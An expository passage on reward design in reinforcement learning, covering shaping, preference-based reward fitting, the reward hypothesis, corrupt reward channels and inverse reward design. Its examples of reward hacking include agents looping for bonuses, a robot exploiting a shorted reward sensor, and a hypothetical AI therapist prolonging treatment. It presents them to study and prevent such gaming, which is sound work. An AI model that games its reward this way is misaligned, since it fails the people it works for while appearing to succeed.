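Jonathan Sorg, who worked with Singh, Lewis and Barto, distinguished two roles that a reward function usually plays at once. It defines the task, by determining which policies count as good, and it guides learning, by giving the agent numbers to learn from. In the worm experiment, fitness defined the task and the reward for novelty guided learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* also uses a different function for each role. One specifies the task, and a teacher who already knows the optimal policy designs the other to help the agent learn faster. The thesis measures the agent's performance only with the function that specifies the task.

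In practice, most designers write a single function for both purposes. Knox reports on a review of 19 papers about reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen included rewards as hints about good driving, such as a reward for staying close to the centre of the lane. He and his colleagues characterised eight of the thirteen in full. None of the eight described the hints separately from the reward for the task, and only one mentioned that hints could do harm.

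Knox also compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. If the reward is 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that crashes after four steps has a return of 3, while the parked car has a return of 0. Seven of nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crashing car the higher return.

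### A careless bonus and a safe one

Designers add hints to the reward because an untrained agent learns very little from a signal of 0, 0, 1. Suppose the can robot's designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for picking up a can. Delivering the can now has a return of 0.5 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.31. But the robot could keep putting the can down and picking it up again, earning 0.5 on every second step forever. The return from this loop is 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy under the new reward function never delivers a can. Any bonus above 0.19 causes the same problem.

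Agents have learned such loops in practice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting targets along the course, the agent circled through the same targets instead of completing the lap.

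In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a type of bonus that avoids this, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives a number for each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up like this:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

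The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and all the later ones each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀). This requires the terminal state to have a potential of 0 or, in a task without an end, γ to be below 1 and Φ to be bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero. The return from s₀ then falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the best option stays the same.

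In the pick-up loop, suppose the potential is 0.5 when the robot holds a can and 0 when its gripper is empty. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking up the can adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Putting it down one step later subtracts 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the loop.

The signal itself can change greatly. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 when the robot is holding the can, 2 at the bin and 0 at the end of the run. The signal 0, 0, 1 becomes 0.9, 0.8, −1, so the robot's only penalty now comes when it lets go of the can at the bin, which is what its designer wants it to do. Its return from the start is still 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Letting go is also still the best action at the bin, because it gives a reward of −1, while holding on to the can gives −0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of −2 if the robot never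 lets go.

Shaping lowers both v(s) and q(s, a) by Φ(s), so it doesn't change their difference, the advantage. Ng, Harada and Russell called the optimal values an especially good potential. With these values (0.81, 0.9 and 1) as potentials, each of the three steps along the robot's route earns 0, and waiting for a step at the start earns −0.081. These rewards equal the advantages, so the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best one. The robot no longer has to look ahead, but a designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task.

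Knox notes that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, one of which is that the agent stores its values in a table. His slides also cite Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial action values. Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to do a task in the initial values or the initial policy instead of in the reward.

### Preferences that track advantage

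When designers cannot write a suitable reward function, they often fit one to people's judgments. They show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which clip in each pair they prefer, and look for a reward function that predicts the answers. The usual model assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards within the clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

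The logistic function turns the difference into a probability, which is one half if the sums are equal.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge clips this way. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car has not hit anything yet, but the authors suspect that most people would choose the second. In their alternative model, people compare the *regret* of each clip, which is the negative of the sum of its advantages. A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of 0.

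They tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants first learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The regret model's average prediction error was 0.57 and the usual model's was 0.62, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. Reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were about 90 preferences or fewer, but those fitted with either model always did when there were about 180 or more. The regret model therefore described these people's preferences somewhat better, though neither model predicted them closely, and the participants had learned the true rewards before they judged anything.

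Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people do judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes the usual model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function and mistakenly uses it as a reward function. They think the same is true of the functions that developers fit to people's preferences between chatbot answers.

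This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, so the highest total reward an agent can get is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values would produce the same rewards.

Fitted advantages contain errors, and one type can't be detected from the preference data. Adding the same amount to every advantage raises the sums for two clips of equal length equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Suppose the can robot's fitted advantages are all 0.1 too high. Used as rewards, they give 0.1 for each step of the delivery and −0.081 + 0.1 = 0.019 for each step of waiting. An agent that adds up these rewards without discounting does best to wait forever, because its total grows without limit. An agent that takes the action with the highest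 fitted advantage in each state still fetches the can, and Knox and colleagues recommend using the fitted function this way.

They checked the effect in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on regret. They predicted that an agent that treated the fitted function as reward would never finish if the function's outputs around some loop had a positive sum, and would always go to a terminal state if every loop had a negative sum. This agent performed differently from one that chose the action with the highest output in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where every reward is 0, brought the highest output in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the bias completely.

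Advantages also go out of date when the world changes. In an example from Knox's slides, an agent on a grid gets 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This reward is similar to an advantage function, and it works until somebody moves the goal. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives would still be correct after the move.

### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues study a more damaging confusion, in which the fitted function represents value. Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

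Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. The best policy always moves on. One round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The intermediate state has a lower reward than the common state, but its value is about 97 higher because the goal is one step away. Suppose a fitted reward function gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Staying there earns 5 per step, while making rounds earns 105/102, or about 1.03. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward therefore stays, and by the true reward function it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

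Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β. The fitted function is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, possibly after shifting and rescaling. They prove that even a small β leads to the worst policy if ε is small enough and M is large enough. With the numbers above, a β slightly over 0.02 is enough.

They also show how an algorithm could learn such a function from preference data. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, so a clip that ends next to the goal looks good even if it contains no reward. Suppose the clips are single steps, each pair starts from the same state, and the algorithm assumes that people consider only the rewards. With unlimited data, it then learns the value function plus a constant.

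This has quite different consequences from the result of Knox and colleagues, although the two sound similar. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in, so an agent gains nothing by remaining in a promising position. In the three-state example, the advantage of staying in the intermediate state is about −1.97. Value does not include this subtraction, so an agent that receives value as reward collects it again at every step, like the robot that keeps picking up the same can.

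Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent cannot often return to high-reward states, and it can easily remain in, or return to, states with high value but low reward. The video game Montezuma's Revenge met both conditions in a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a fitted reward function. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and the game ended once it completed the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the fitted reward was high while the agent climbed, which suggests that the fitted function included the value of being on the ladder.

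Their other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward function fitted to experts' choices between transcripts. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer periods. If the fitted function rewards the short periods, the AI therapist could keep asking for them indefinitely, because a patient who recovers stops coming and brings no further reward. Marklund and colleagues have proved their result on slight confusion only for the three-state example, and they expect real fitted functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

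## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

The can robot's reward was easy to design because the goal was already a number of cans. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of "a received scalar signal" (a scalar is a single number). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the hypothesis as a background assumption of the whole field.

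Sutton's hypothesis requires only a reward signal. Most theorems about it concern a *Markov reward function*, which is more restrictive because its output can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the counter on the bin sends a 1 only for every tenth can. The agent still receives one number per step, as the hypothesis requires, but that number depends on how many cans have already gone in. No function R(s, a, s′) can produce it unless the state includes that count.

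Much of the dispute comes from treating these two claims as one. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar Markov reward function can express certain tasks, including some with several objectives and some that call for caution about risk. It concludes that the hypothesis is false, but that follows only if a critic with a memory couldn't express them either. Differing definitions of "reward function" add to the confusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines reward functions over whole histories, so the tenth-can rule counts as one, whereas Abel and colleagues use the term only for the Markov kind.

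### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, that maximises reward. Alice has to translate her task into a Markov reward function. Her task can take one of three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function captures her task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are.
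- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks the policies, and their expected returns from the start state must follow her ranking. This lets her distinguish between bad policies. In a grid world with a goal and a fire, for example, walking into the fire is worse than standing still.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

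For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward function captures. In one of their examples, Bob must always move in the same direction across a grid, but may choose any direction. The result for sets of policies does not hold in every finite environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as if it did. In an environment with only one state, Alice can always give a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

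### Sweeping and mopping

The simplest proof uses two states and two actions. A cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a corridor, starting in the kitchen, and at each step it either sweeps or mops. Its designer wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which. Two of the four deterministic policies are therefore acceptable.

Suppose that a Markov reward function makes both of them optimal.

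1. Sweeping the kitchen and mopping the corridor is optimal, so sweeping is an optimal action in the kitchen and mopping is an optimal action in the corridor.
2. Mopping the kitchen and sweeping the corridor is optimal too, so mopping is also an optimal action in the kitchen and sweeping in the corridor.
3. Both actions are therefore optimal in both rooms.
4. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. Sweeping both rooms is therefore optimal, and so is mopping both.

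Even if the acceptable policies can have slightly different returns, no reward function makes both returns higher than those of the unacceptable policies. The robot alternates between the rooms whatever it does, so each policy's return is the sum of a kitchen part and a corridor part. The two acceptable policies together contain four parts, one for each action in each room. The two unacceptable policies contain the same four parts, so both pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too.

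The designer can still get the rooms cleaned properly. A reward of 1 for sweeping the kitchen and 1 for mopping the corridor makes that policy the only optimal one, and she can single out any of the other three policies in the same way. But she cannot convey that the opposite arrangement, mopping the kitchen and sweeping the corridor, would be just as good.

The obstacle disappears if the state includes the robot's last action as well as the room. The reward can then be 1 when the robot's action differs from its last one, and 0 otherwise or on the first step. With γ at 0.9, the four policies have these returns:

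| Kitchen | Corridor | Reward signal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |
| Mop | Sweep | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |
| Sweep | Sweep | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Mop | Mop | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

The signal is still a single number at each step, and only the state has changed. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machines serve the same purpose for longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as holding just enough memory to make a reward function Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work.

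To check how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward function could capture some of the sets, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. To test a set, they used linear programming to look for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. This method runs in polynomial time and finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. However, Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

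### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the problem from the other side and ask what a goal must be like for reward to express it. They model a goal as a preference between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries, which give each history a probability. Four of their axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

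- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

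A preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks the lotteries by their expected utility. This is enough to define a scalar reward. At each step, the critic can give the agent a reward equal to the change in utility, u(history so far plus the new step) − u(history so far). The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. However, the critic may have to store the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues note that a critic with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward.

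A Markov reward function requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A mean that the agent first experiences a transition t, which is one observation and one action, and then faces lottery A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

for every t, A and B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. An earlier event may therefore shrink the difference between two futures, or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

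If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If we treat u(t) as the reward for t, this is the familiar rule that a return equals the next reward plus the discounted return after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward function if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

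The cleaning task violates the fifth axiom. After the robot has swept the kitchen, the designer prefers mopping the corridor to sweeping it. After it has mopped the kitchen, she prefers sweeping the corridor. Under the axiom, the difference in utility between mopping and sweeping the corridor is a nonnegative multiple of u(mop corridor) − u(sweep corridor) in both cases, so it cannot be positive in one and negative in the other.

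### One number or several

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, defend scalar reward, but their main hypothesis is about the abilities an agent develops, whereas Sutton's is about the goals that reward can express. They propose that perception, language, social skill and other parts of intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. Their evidence includes the program AlphaZero, which received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 until then, and learned openings and tactics without separate objectives for them. They also imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and even build a company.

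"Reward is enough" argues that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a general method for maximising reward should cover.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a list with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums never rank some compromises first. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the compromise scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. A scalar signal can still favor the compromise if it isn't a weighted sum. For example, a critic that keeps both totals until the end of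 the run and then gives the smaller one as the reward scores the three policies 0, 0 and 4.

Strict priorities are a more serious problem. In a *lexicographic* order, the second objective matters only when options tie on the first, and Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar can represent this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a preference of this kind, where any chance of a disaster, however small, outweighs any gain. A penalty of 1,000 does not capture it, because an agent that stands to gain 1 will accept a risk below about one in a thousand. A larger penalty only lowers that threshold. The preference violates continuity, and its utility has to be a pair of numbers, one for the probability of safety and one for how well things go if the agent stays safe. Much of the standard theory still holds, including the result that some deterministic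 policy is best from every starting state.

No scalar signal can express this preference over all lotteries, even if the critic stores the full history. But few people have such goals. A can robot that followed this goal would never leave its charger if driving added a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the robot has only finitely many policies to choose from, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, so a large enough penalty for disaster will always outweigh the gain from a riskier policy.

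Constraints cause a different problem. Suppose the designer wants as many cans as possible, with an average of at most one collision a day. Plan A collects 10 cans a day with no collisions, and plan B collects 30 with two. B breaks the limit, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays at home. With B it averages 15 cans and one collision, which is allowed, and with A it averages 5 cans. She now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their definition of a goal. But a factory with a legal limit on its average emissions has this kind of objective, so one could also conclude that the definition is too narrow.

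A reward made of several numbers can also substitute for memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that captures it. In the cleaning task, the designer could count sweeping with one number and mopping with another, and set a minimum for each.

Vamplew and colleagues also doubt on biological grounds that a single reward signal could combine an animal's drives, because hunger and pain act over different timescales and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. But a scalar reward function can take hunger and thirst as inputs, as it did in Singh and colleagues' grid experiment. Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can report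 which trade-off led to a bad decision. It still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for ranking lists of values, one value per objective. If that rule satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a single utility would produce the same choices.

### Whether goals must obey the axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the reward hypothesis is one of three assumptions that have shaped the field too much. The paper accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but questions whether every goal has to satisfy the axioms. The completeness axiom requires ranking even happiness against justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. Calling the two equally good does not solve this, because a slight improvement to one would then make it the better choice, whereas someone who finds them incomparable may still be unable to choose.

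They also object that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Suppose a designer scores each lottery by the average number of cans minus three times the variance. One can for certain scores 1 and no cans scores 0. A coin toss between one can and none has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. The designer therefore prefers one can to none, but would rather have none than an even chance of one. No scalar signal can express these preferences by its expected sum, but the fault seems to lie in the preferences rather than the axiom. Ordinary caution, where each extra can is worth less than the one before, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

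People often violate the axioms when they choose. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational choices do not show that the goal is irrational. This answers the evidence from human error but not the objection about incomparable values, since a person could refuse to rank happiness and justice even after careful thought. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts the theorem, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture.

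Abel and Ho propose treating reward as a language for goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank policies the same way. A designer can then choose between languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov reward, for example, is convenient because dynamic programming works well with it. Whether reward only describes a goal or is the goal itself is a separate question.

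Abel and Ho rate several alternatives as more expressive than Markov reward, among them the average reward per step over an endless run. However, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that Markov reward can express and average reward cannot. The policies in that example differ in whether they ever reach a certain state, and a single visit does not change an average over endless time. The same paper shows that *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements such as "the robot eventually reaches the kitchen", can express a version of the cleaning task that Markov reward cannot, but fails on another ordering that Markov reward can express.

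## Is the reward signal the goal itself or evidence about the goal?

Even if a reward function expresses the designer's goal perfectly, the critic that implements it can make mistakes. Suppose the can robot empties a dustpan into the bin, and the litter contains a can with probability 0.2. The counter sends a 1 with probability 0.9 if there is a can and 0.1 if there isn't. This time it sends a 1.

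Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a robot has put a can in the bin. A counter sends the robot a reward signal of 1 with probability 0.9 if the can is there and 0.1 if it isn't, and otherwise sends 0. On the *constitutive* reading of reward, receiving the signal is success, so a robot that receives a 1 has earned 1 even if there is no can in the bin. On the *evidential* reading, success is a can in the bin, and the signal is fallible evidence of it. The total probability of a 1 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so after receiving one, the robot should believe there is a can with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. After a 0, that probability would be 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

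### Two jobs for one number

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends the evidential reading as an account of humans and other animals. He starts from the idea that reward is supposed to provide a learning signal simple enough for innate mechanisms to produce, and also to be what the animal is ultimately trying to obtain.

One view, *nativism*, identifies reward with the signals that food, sex and injury innately trigger. These signals can drive learning, but they are implausible as the ultimate aim. If they were, science and love would only be means to producing them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. The *goal-based view* instead identifies reward with achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem. But people presumably learn these goals, and that learning would itself need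 a target.

For de Font-Reaulx, the reward signal is evidence about the goal, which is a hidden quantity called *basic value*. The brain uses the signal to update its estimates of that quantity. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to update its estimate of an object's distance, not of the retina's own state. Reasoning can also change the estimates of basic value. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

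It is harder to say what makes an animal's reward signal inaccurate. Whether there is a can in the bin is a matter of fact, but de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it correct. Designers of artificial agents can avoid this difficulty by specifying the hidden quantity themselves.

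### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each transition. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ, uses them as evidence to update its beliefs about θ, and tries to maximise basic value over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its standard Markov decision process, is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value.

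An agent can learn the right values without calculating with probabilities. Temporal-difference learning with values stored in a table converges on them if, for each transition, the signal equals the basic value on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

The counter at the bin doesn't meet this condition, since its signal averages 0.9 with a can and 0.1 without one. A designer who knows these error rates can correct the signal by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. A 1 becomes 1.125, a 0 becomes −0.125, and the averages become 1 and 0. An ordinary learning program then learns the same values as it would from a perfect counter. The two interpretations of the signal lead to different behaviour only if the agent has other information about the can, or if the errors vary in ways that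 the correction misses.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes questioned the distinction in an online exchange with de Font-Reaulx under his blog post *Reward Function Design*. For Byrnes, the reward function is whatever function serves as the reward in the learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to it is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. In a finite environment that the agent has fully explored, most algorithms eventually produce an agent that maximises reward. In other cases, the agent may not be aware of the reward function.

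Byrnes asked for an example of each kind of algorithm. De Font-Reaulx gave temporal-difference learning as an example of the constitutive kind. For the evidential kind, he described an agent that maximises a hidden quantity it observes with random noise, but he knew of no well-known algorithm that fitted exactly. He also agreed with most of Byrnes's points about trained agents, but considered them a separate matter.

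Byrnes was right to ask for an algorithm. An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal needs hypotheses about what the goal is and a model of how the reward signal depends on it. Q-learning has neither, so calling its reward "evidence" doesn't change what it does.

Byrnes also thinks that neither reading fits people's feelings about their innate drives. His post discusses people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would produce a large reward. He attributes this to people planning with a learned value function, which can disagree with the reward function. De Font-Reaulx could reply that these people are discounting a signal they know to be misleading, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

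### Corrupt rewards

Correcting the counter was easy because the designer knew its error rates. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that don't know how the signal relates to the goal. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* has a true reward Ṙ(s) for each state, an observed reward R̂(s), and a *corruption function* C that connects them:

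R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In one example, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing elsewhere. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out over repeated visits. The model also covers mistakes in the reward function itself. For the light-beam counter, C turns the true reward of 0 for a coffee cup into 1.

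Everitt and colleagues first show that the problem is unsolvable without some assumption about the errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards but with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r. For example, if baking cakes is worth 1 and showering 0 in one world, baking is worth 0 and showering 1 in the other. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

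They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Next they assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With n states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n. The second agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. It settles on the state with the highest expected true reward, given its initial beliefs and the rewards it observes, and that state may be corrupt.

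This is a worst-case result, so an agent that treats reward as evidence and starts with accurate beliefs could still do well on average. But treating reward as evidence is not enough if the agent cannot check it independently.

### Cross-checking and random choice

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state. The household robot would do better if it could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

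Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one state corrupts the observations an agent makes there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Suppose instead that the agent can observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 and 1 each time. These must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

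More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must be correct. If this is possible for every state, the evidential agent's average regret falls to zero over time. Stories about other situations could provide such evidence, as could a person's careful evaluations back in the laboratory. The result assumes that errors depend on the state the agent is in, not the state it is learning about, so it wouldn't help if people misjudged the value of showers everywhere.

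When an agent cannot cross-check rewards, it can pick at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than relying on the single highest reading. This is called *quantilising*. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent will probably pick a good one. Under the same assumptions as before, with a suitable threshold and at most 0.1% of states corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

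Everitt and colleagues compared Q-learning with quantilising agents on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good squares had a true reward of 0.9. With four good squares, Q-learning averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt square stayed there. Quantilising also requires the agent to visit every state first, which is impractical in a large environment.

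### Inverse reward design

The reward function that a designer writes down can also be treated as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call the written function a *proxy* for the true one, and assume that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind:

P(proxy | true function, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

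Here V is the expected true return of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true reward functions are likely, given the proxy it received.

Suppose the can robot's designer writes a function that gives 1 for any object in the bin, and tests it in an office where the only loose objects are cans. If the true function penalised cans, she would probably not have chosen this one, because the tests would have gone badly. But the tests would have gone the same way whether the true function rewarded or penalised cups. The robot should therefore be confident about cans and remain as uncertain about cups as it was initially.

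This uncertainty doesn't automatically make the robot cautious. Suppose leaving a cup alone is worth 0, and throwing it in the bin is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Throwing it in has an expected value of 0.2, so a robot that maximises expected reward will do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average reward function. They instead draw a sample of likely reward functions and choose the plan whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. A robot that plans this way leaves the cup alone, because throwing it in is worth −1 in the worst case.

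In experiments on inverse reward design, a robot crossed a grid to reach a target. The designer's reward function covered dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that optimized the function as written often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning did so far less often. The improvement was smaller when the function scored the output of a terrain classifier that was trained without lava and sometimes misclassified it as the target.

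Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be important for robots to ask the designer about cases they are unsure of. The design process can provide more evidence too. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy reward function for each training environment, and the robot combines these proxies as independent evidence about one true reward function.

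### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A person's behaviour is another source of evidence. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) see two problems with using this method to give robots their goals. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would want to drink coffee itself. Second, the most efficient way to make coffee is not the best way to teach someone else to make it.

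They therefore model the situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

In one example, a human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so if θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A human who thinks only about her own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

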